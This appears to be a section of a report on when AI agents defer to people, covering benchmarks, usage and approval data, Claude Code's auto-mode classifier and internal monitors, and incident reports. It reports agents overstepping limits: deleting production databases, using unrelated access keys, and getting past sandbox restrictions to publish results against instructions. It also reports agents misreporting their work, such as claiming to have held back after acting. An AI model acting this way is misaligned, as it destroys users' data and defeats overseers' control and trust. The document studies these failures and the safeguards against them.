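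*CLEAT* (2026) trains a controller by comparing what happens when an agent goes ahead with what happens when it first asks a particular question. This estimates the question's value to that agent, with its flaws, rather than to an ideal decision-maker. The value can be negative if the agent misuses the answer, even when asking carries no penalty. Neth's agent that doubts its own reasoning has the same reason to refuse free information.

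### Acts that cannot be undone

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed act. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the act is reversible. In one pair, the instruction is to clean up generated files, and the proposed act either moves an image to the trash or permanently deletes it. Pochampally ran each scenario five times on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

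Making an act irreversible lowered the share of trials in which a model chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. The share fell more, by 78 to 100 points, when the user had not asked for the act. Higher stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points, and whether other people would see the result had little effect. The size of the irreversibility effect is uncertain, because Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs used to test stakes or reversibility also differed in some other respect.

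Three computer science students had labeled the scenarios. Where a majority of them would have checked first, the models often acted without checking, GPT-5.6 Sol in 55 per cent of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 20 per cent. The students agreed with one another only moderately, so these figures measure how often the models departed from one small group's judgment.

Ten models also received 48 of the scenarios as tasks. They had simulated tools and could ask the user a question at any point, but the prompt didn't mention permission or show them the proposed act. Every model asked less often than it had said an agent should when it judged the act from outside. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen asking for permission in 47.5 per cent of its judgments, but it ended only 4.2 per cent of its tasks with a question. Several things changed between the two settings, so the experiment can't identify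 the cause. The results do show that a model's answers about when an agent should ask are poor evidence of when the model itself will ask.

When the agents asked, Pochampally always replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then used the proposed tool after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of the questions about timing, since the reply didn't specify when to act. Deferring also requires accepting a refusal, which the experiment didn't test because the reply was never no.

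*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting evidence, which means that the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it does the right thing in both tasks, so an agent that always acts scores 0, as does one that always refuses. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 per cent.

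About half the tasks required changes such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest required only a report. The models held back correctly in 59 per cent of the tasks that required changes and 62 per cent of the others, so they were no more careful when they were about to change something. This doesn't contradict Pochampally's finding about reversibility, because many changes can be undone and Liu and colleagues compared different tasks, not versions of the same one. But the agents in their experiment were acting, and Pochampally also found much less caution in actions than in judgments.

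The agents often took steps in the wrong order. In one task, a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. Checking the new booking first would have lost nothing, since the user would have kept the old seat. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures happened after a tool had already returned the warning sign, so these agents failed to act on information they already had.

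In 115 runs, or 2.6 per cent, the agent acted and then told the user that it had not. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in about one in ten tasks that involved changes and called for holding back. An overseer who reads only the final message would wrongly conclude that the agent had held back.

Newer models were not reliably better at holding back. Claude and Gemini models improved across generations, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek series became better at completing tasks and worse at holding back. Solving the ordinary version of a task didn't make a given model any more likely to hold back in the version that called for it.

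Explicit rules worked much better. When Pochampally wrote a rule for when an agent should ask, the three models tested on it followed it in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, and all their errors were needless questions. Designers who can say in advance which acts need approval can thus get deference without relying on the model's uncertainty. But the rule covers only the acts they thought of, and it is easier to follow in short test cases than through a long task.

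### Asking before side effects accumulate

In a long task, the timing of a question matters as much as whether the agent asks it. Lin and colleagues give a rule from research on "learning to defer", in which a model may pass a decision to an expert. The model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 and the loss from a mistake is 1. If the model is wrong 30 per cent of the time on one kind of question and the expert 28 per cent, the model should answer. If the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time on another kind and the expert 1 per cent, it should defer. The model may therefore be right to defer on the question it is surer about.

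For agents that take many steps, Lin and colleagues compare the expected utility of intervening now with that of continuing:

$$A_i(h) = E[U \mid \text{intervene}, h] - E[U \mid \text{continue}, h]$$

They stress that an agent can recover the most utility by deferring before it commits itself, and that this amount may shrink as side effects accumulate. For the assistant with a hundred archives that belong to one owner, her answer about whether she treasures the records is worth 400 before the first deletion, 200 after 50 deletions, and 4 before the last one. The assistant is equally uncertain throughout because it learns nothing as it deletes, so an agent that asks whenever its uncertainty passes a fixed threshold can't respond to this difference. Likewise, two agents may be equally likely to fail even though one has opened the wrong file and the other has emailed the wrong person.

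To ask in time, an agent must detect trouble while it can still change course, and its confidence in each step may not be enough for that. Lin and colleagues give the example of a task with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. An agent that reports 50 per cent confidence in each step is right about both, and multiplying the two gives a 25 per cent chance of finishing the task. But if the same coin toss decides both steps, the true chance is 50 per cent if they succeed or fail together and 0 if one succeeds only when the other fails. An agent can therefore be accurate about every step and still misjudge whether to interrupt the task.

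Lin and colleagues also recorded the confidence that agents built on four models reported during tasks of up to 50 steps. These reports did not consistently predict success better than a simple baseline that used only the number of steps taken. You and colleagues found that models ask more often when they are less confident, but an agent that relies on this signal during a long task may ask at the wrong moments and go ahead when it should have stopped.

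## What usage records show about approval and oversight

In most of these experiments, a program that knew the right answer replied to the agent's questions immediately. In records of real use from 2025 and 2026, the agents deal with people, who get tired, run several agents at once and go home in the evening. Most of the records come from Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, and OpenAI, maker of the GPT models, which both sell coding agents and benefit when customers leave the agents running. The main exception is a study of one software company by outside researchers.

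### How much an approval tells the agent

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. An approval rate can't show whether people judge the requests. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a reviewer who refuses only the three harmful ones has the same approval rate as one who refuses three at random.

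To measure how often people refuse a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

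Suppose the archive's owner stops 13.6 per cent of harmful deletions, as the testers did, and 3 per cent of beneficial ones, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse requests of any kind. Asking her is then worth about 0.35 more than deleting at once (0.136 × 4 − 0.03 × 6.6), compared with 4 more if she never erred. Her approval lowers the probability that she treasures the records only from 10 to 9 per cent. If she stopped only 5 per cent of harmful deletions, the rate in the long sessions, asking would gain 0.002, so almost any loss from waiting would outweigh it.

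Real users may do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to want a low figure. Still, the decline over a session is what most people would expect from anyone who answers the same question fifty times.

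Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, which the user can compare with what she wants. To judge a request to run a command, she often has to predict what a line of code will do, and the agent may know that better than she does. This fits Russell's account of why people's answers are valuable. But users also see plans less often than commands, and a developer may have to approve dozens or hundreds of commands a day. Some users probably also reject a plan just to have it reworked. Anthropic's figures don't separate these explanations.

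### From approving to interrupting

Many users let agents act without asking for approval each time. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance. Most of these rules cover programs that can run any code, so in practice they approve almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests.

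People oversee agents differently as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each act.

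This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Some interruptions also aren't corrections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stepped in to supply missing technical context or put something right in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Even when people watch carefully, they are relying on the agent to stop when told instead of asking first, and a stop order helps only with actions the agent hasn't yet taken or that someone can still undo.

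Claude Code also stops of its own accord, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. Its most common reasons for stopping were:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
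| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In about half of its stops, Claude Code was asking what the person wanted, either to have them choose an approach or to clarify a vague request. This is better than the experiments of Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest, in which agents almost never asked unless told to. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and Claude Code's planning mode may also increase the number of these stops. Anthropic warns that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. A model classified the reasons for stopping, and nobody knows how many questions the agent should have asked but didn't.

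### Reviewers with twice the work

A developer who wants to change shared code usually submits a pull request, which colleagues can examine before the change takes effect. This is deferring in nearly the sense used so far, since the developer proposes a change and waits for an answer. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. They analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared its data but took no part in the analysis.

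The company reached its target in the tenth month, and by then it attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

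Human attention stayed about the same as the number of pull requests grew. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If the unreviewed share and the total volume are measured from the same baseline, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the fall in comments doesn't prove that reviewers exercised less judgment. He and colleagues looked for signs of harm and found none. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The reviews that disappeared may seldom have caught anything, or the automated reviewers may have caught as much. But He and colleagues point out that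 these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet and code that becomes harder to maintain. They conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

The mandate also made review delays matter more, because a pull request didn't count towards the target until it was merged. AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the merge than others of similar size by the same author. Late in the study, the company began to send some changes through automated review and approval instead. In effect, it replaced a slow source of information with a fast one, as the archive assistant did when it searched the owner's letters. Researchers have only begun to evaluate how informative automated reviewers are.

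### How long agents run alone

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds in the months before Anthropic published its study, so the user was usually probably still at her desk when it stopped, and a question would have delayed little. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, though it declined somewhat afterwards. If a person leaves for 45 minutes and the agent has a question after five, it either waits 40 minutes or guesses.

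People also run more agents at once. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organization used less agent time than human time until June 2026. By mid-August, it used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Even if the researchers did nothing but watch agents, each would have to watch about three. A growing number run four or more at once. If each of four agents asked a question every half hour, and each answer took two minutes, the researcher would spend 16 minutes of every hour answering.

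Agents still often need human help on longer tasks. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Inside Anthropic, interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that agents need less help than they did, though they still need some. OpenAI's figure covers interventions of every kind, so it doesn't separate cases where the agent asked for help from cases where somebody happened to notice a problem.

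The same Anthropic study found less human involvement in harder tasks. Among agents that customers built on Anthropic's programming interface (API), a person was involved in 87 per cent of tool calls (single uses of a tool) on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Asking a person is probably more valuable on complex tasks, because they leave more for the agent to interpret. But approving every step also takes longer when there are more steps, and this seems to outweigh the added value of asking.

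At the largest scale, having a person approve every decision is impractical. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how well they oversee their agents, and gives figures for Anthropic's own agents. According to Mint's report on those figures, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. If each approval took five seconds, approving all of them would take about 8,700 people working full-time.

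Anthropic uses an automatic monitor that checks every action before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 in a month. Another system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. An agent monitored this way waits for an answer from software, which can infer what the person wants only from its rules and records.

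The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely try anything harmful or that the monitor rarely notices when they do. To tell which, we would need an estimate of how many harmful actions the monitor misses. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

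Outsiders can check such claims only as far as the company allows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was about the speed of research rather than oversight. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers.

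### The share of actions that nobody can undo

It matters less that people approve almost everything if most of the actions can be reversed. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API, Anthropic classified only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. About 80 per cent of all the calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way.

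At a rate of 0.8 per cent, an agent that makes 200 tool calls takes 1.6 irreversible actions on average, though some agents will take many and others none. The sample also gives more weight to work with many small steps, such as editing files, so the share of whole tasks that include an irreversible action is probably higher than 0.8 per cent. The shares are averages over all actions, so they don't show whether a person was involved in the irreversible ones.

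A Claude model made all the classifications, judging each call separately. In manual checks, it was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent figure for human involvement is an upper limit. The model also could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Customers may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see, which would make real oversight better than it appears.

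Claude Code's automatic check, called auto mode, treats actions differently depending on how easily someone could undo them. According to Anthropic, the agent may read files and search without a check because neither changes anything. It may also edit files inside the project, because developers normally keep these under version control, which lets them review and reverse each edit. Other actions, including most commands, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them. It has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, overwriting a project's shared history, sending internal data outside the organization or disabling logs.

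When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it has to turn to the person. If nobody is available to answer, the program shuts it down. This caution comes from the software around the agent, not from doubt about its objective.

In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and refused only six that it would have allowed. Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve would have reduced missed commands from 116 to 110. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but stresses that it would still have let through 11 per cent of these actions.

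The classifier did somewhat worse on a small set of real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Asking the user would have settled the matter. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

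Anthropic chose to accept more of these errors in exchange for fewer interruptions. The classifier's fast first stage misses 6.6 per cent of the 52 actions but blocks 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags, which cuts needless blocks to 0.4 per cent but raises misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

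Evidence from real sessions favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But a model again did the grading, and people chose their own mode, so they may have used manual approval for riskier work.

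Two older safeguards limit the damage when an action is wrongly approved. One is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent can't reach anything valuable. It is safe, but somebody has to configure each new capability, and giving the agent access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments even with the classifier on. The other is version control, which protects only the work developers have saved to it, so the classifier now checks for unsaved changes before a command that could discard them.

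### Code, email and unattended work

Whether the conditions for deference hold depends on the setting:

| Setting | Informative answers | Cheap waiting | Acts someone can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with version control, person present | Weak for single commands, better for plans | Usually | Edits yes, bulk deletions and live systems often no |
| Email and payments | Probably good for the recipient or the amount | Often | Seldom |
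| Long tasks without supervision | None until someone returns | No | Depends on what the agent can reach |

Coding with a person present is the best-documented use of agents, since software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Mistakes are also unusually easy to catch there, because a developer can run a program to see whether it works before anyone relies on it. She can therefore judge an agent's output without redoing the work. In law, medicine or finance, judging the result may take as much expertise as producing it.

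Asking first should be most useful for email and payments. A person can usually tell at a glance whether she wants to write to this customer or pay this amount, a short delay often does no harm, and she can't take back the message or the money afterwards. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The evidence is thin, however. On a scale from 1 to 10 for how independently agents worked, automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 and cryptocurrency trades 7.7. Their risk scores were low, at 1.7 and 2.2. Anthropic couldn't tell whether anyone had executed the trades, and people may have approved the reminders when they set up the agents.

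Long tasks without supervision need a different arrangement, because the work stops when the agent asks a question. According to Anthropic, a team at Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning. The engineers give feedback only once, on the result. This works well for code that has no effect until somebody merges it, but it doesn't protect against anything the agents did to outside systems during the night.

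In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on several paid plans, not only in Claude Code. The safety tests it had published were specific to Claude Code, where users can usually undo an agent's edits by restoring an earlier version, which they can't do with an email the agent has sent.

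## Incident reports of agents that acted without consulting anyone

Incident reports describe single decisions, often in enough detail to check whether someone was there to answer, whether waiting would have done harm, and whether the choice was still open. Averages over a million tool calls can't show why a particular agent didn't ask. The reports record what people told the agent, what it did, and sometimes what the model wrote when asked to explain, but none shows an agent weighing several objectives. The cases can therefore illustrate the conditions for deference, but they don't test the theory.

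### A database deleted during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for founders of software businesses. In July 2025 he spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. The agent also had a file of standing instructions that required it to show him every proposal and get explicit permission before making changes. SaaStr says he gave the agent eleven more warnings in capital letters.

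The agent nevertheless deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes Lemkin's screenshots, in which the model wrote that it had acted without permission because the database "appeared empty". The model also told him, falsely, that nobody could restore the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollbacks as covering database changes. Lemkin permanently lost only some time, but he could easily have believed the model and given up.

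All three conditions for deference held. Lemkin was in conversation with the agent and had already given his answer in writing, waiting during a freeze does no harm, and the database would still have been there an hour later.

The agent may have mistakenly believed that the database was empty. Deleting it would then have seemed harmless under every candidate objective, so the agent would have had no reason to ask Lemkin, however unsure it was about what he wanted. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because a language model that has to explain an act will produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason played any part. This model was also wrong about the rollback in the same conversation, and Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what it said.

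The instructions may also have lost influence over the course of such a long project. Two days after the deletion, Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in a tool like this, and seconds later the agent broke the freeze again. Unlike Carey's hard-coded stop order, the freeze existed only as text for the model to read.

### A deletion meant for a test copy

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Jer Crane, the founder, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

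The agent ran into mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It used an access key from a file unrelated to the job. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the live data, and the backups stored with it were deleted too. The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to reconstruct the rest from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported.

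Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the project's rules forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy and that it should have asked first or found a harmless fix.

The agent could probably have asked first. Crane complained to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, and a login problem in a test copy is seldom urgent. If the model's explanation is right, the agent misjudged the risk. Suppose deleting a test volume saves ten minutes of work, deleting live data loses 100 hours, and asking a question takes two minutes. An expected-value maximizer would skip the question only if it put the chance that the volume held live data below 1 in 3,000, and a guess doesn't justify that much confidence. The agent could also have checked whether the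 live system used the same volume, which would have taken less effort than asking a person.

Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A key he had created for managing web addresses could erase a volume and its backups with one command and no confirmation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that customers couldn't easily tell which one to choose. Both sides had a stake in their accounts, since Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure. The loose permissions explain why the mistake did so much damage, but not why the agent acted without asking.

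### Results published against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. In an internal test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that improved results considerably. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. To do so, it spent an hour getting past the test environment's restrictions on outside access.

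OpenAI soon removed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries credited the method, including one by a rival company's model.

This case comes closest to doubt about the objective. The model had two instructions that named different places to post, and an agent weighing several candidate objectives would have given each some probability. The model could have posted to Slack first, which would have satisfied one instruction without ruling out the other, and asked there whether to publish as well. OpenAI mentions no deadline. The conditions for asking therefore seem to have been met, but the model chose the irreversible option.

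The barrier was itself evidence of what OpenAI wanted, like the hand that reaches for the coffee robot's switch in Russell's example. A defender of the model might call the test setup faulty because it gave the model contradictory instructions and left a hole in the barrier, but that explains only the model's first step.

Forgetting is another possible cause. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember improved their behavior, though it doesn't specifically attribute the GitHub entry to forgetting.

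OpenAI also writes that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit such a barrier. In the same contest, the earlier models gave up on publishing because they were less persistent and found no way through, rather than out of deference, and a later model that was able to carry on did so.

### A model withheld for exceeding its authority

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety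 systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority.

This is a pattern across tests, not an incident, and the press accounts don't describe any single task. It is therefore impossible to say which condition was missing, or whether any act would have been hard to undo outside a test. (Agents under test have also broken into real computer systems, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) and others have reported.)

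The reports are more informative about training. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, but worse at staying within its limits. Jain described balancing the two as difficult, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Raising the reward for asking questions makes an agent overstep less, but it also makes the agent try fewer hard tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing a training task and 0 for stopping to ask, and graders subtract 5 points for an unauthorized act. Let $p$ be the chance that the next step is unauthorized. An agent that is sure it can finish expects $1 - 5p$ from carrying on, so it learns to carry on whenever $p$ is below 20 per cent. If asking earned 0.8 points, that limit would fall to 4 per cent, but an agent with less than an 80 per cent chance of finishing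 would then score better by asking than by trying, even when it was certain of its authority.

This is consistent with Vijayvargiya and colleagues' suspicion that current training rewards finishing tasks too heavily. This explanation is still a conjecture for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI announced only that it would investigate the cause.

### What the reports leave out

Incident reports don't show how often agents ask before acting, because when an agent asks before deleting a database and the owner says no, there is no incident to report. Suppose agents face a million dangerous deletions and ask before 999 in every 1,000. They would carry out 1,000 without asking, the same number as agents that face only 1,000 and never ask. The incident reports would look alike, although the first group is far more careful.

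The largest count comes from Cyera, a data security company. *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report from РИАМО, summarizes Cyera's study of 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies and 137 involved actual damage, which in 65 cases came from deleted data. The agents had almost always run dangerous commands without asking for confirmation. This study also can't show how often agents fail to ask, because it started from things that went wrong.

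When an agent acts without asking and things turn out well, that also goes unreported, so the reports make acting alone look more harmful than it usually is. Which failures become public depends on who chooses to describe them. The Replit and PocketOS cases became known because the founders posted about them, and OpenAI decided which of its own failures to describe.

The cause of such an incident can be disputed. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a television season, and that the producers would have to re-edit it from the raw footage. The broadcaster's investigation instead attributed the deletion to "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

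Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* recounts how, in November 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had left a message that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes, and asked how to restore them. He recovered the files from copies kept by Dropbox. If the deletion was a slip, it had nothing to do with deference, because the agent didn't know it was about to delete anything and so couldn't have considered asking.

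Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible acts would have prevented most of the 344 company cases. That is doubtful if people confirm as carelessly as Anthropic's testers did. At the testers' refusal rate of 13.6 per cent, confirmation requests would have stopped about 9 of the 65 deletions. The estimate may be closer to the truth for agents that ask only before irreversible acts, because people would see few requests and might check each one more carefully.

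Tests that count every occasion avoid the selection problem, but their results depend on which occasions the tester includes. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1 Astra, stayed within its authorized scope better than its predecessor did. OpenAI's evidence included a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks. Mint reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute found the same model more likely than two earlier ones to make unauthorized attacks in the institute's own simulations. Both findings may be correct, because the tasks differed.

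### What developers changed

| Developer | Change | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate databases for development and live use | The agent can't reach live data by default |
| Replit | A mode for planning only | The user can discuss changes that the agent can't make |
| Railway | A 48-hour delay on all deletions, including backups | The owner can undo a mistake |
| OpenAI, long-running model | Training to remember instructions over long runs | The agent is less likely to lose an answer it already has |
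| OpenAI, long-running model | A monitor that follows the whole course of the work and can pause it | Software alerts the user when the agent doesn't ask |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release | Users aren't exposed to the model |

Only the training on long runs changes the agent itself. The other measures limit what the agent can reach or make its actions easier to undo, and they would work equally well on an agent that was certain of a wrong objective.

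Replit also gave its agent access to the company's documentation so that it could describe recovery options correctly. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation of databases was still in beta when Replit introduced it. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode could enforce a freeze, since the user still needs a way to stop the agent outside that mode.

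OpenAI suspended internal use of the long-running model while it built the new safeguards. It then replayed earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, a computing resource disappeared and the model began, without a good reason, to explore other machines, including some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks. The replay covered only a few sessions, and OpenAI graded the results itself.

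Railway's delay is the simplest of these measures. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so with a 48-hour window he could have undone it in a few clicks. The same window wouldn't have helped OpenAI with the GitHub entry, because the other contestants had copied the method before the company closed the page. For publications, emails and payments, the delay has to come before the act takes effect, which again raises the question of who checks it in the meantime.
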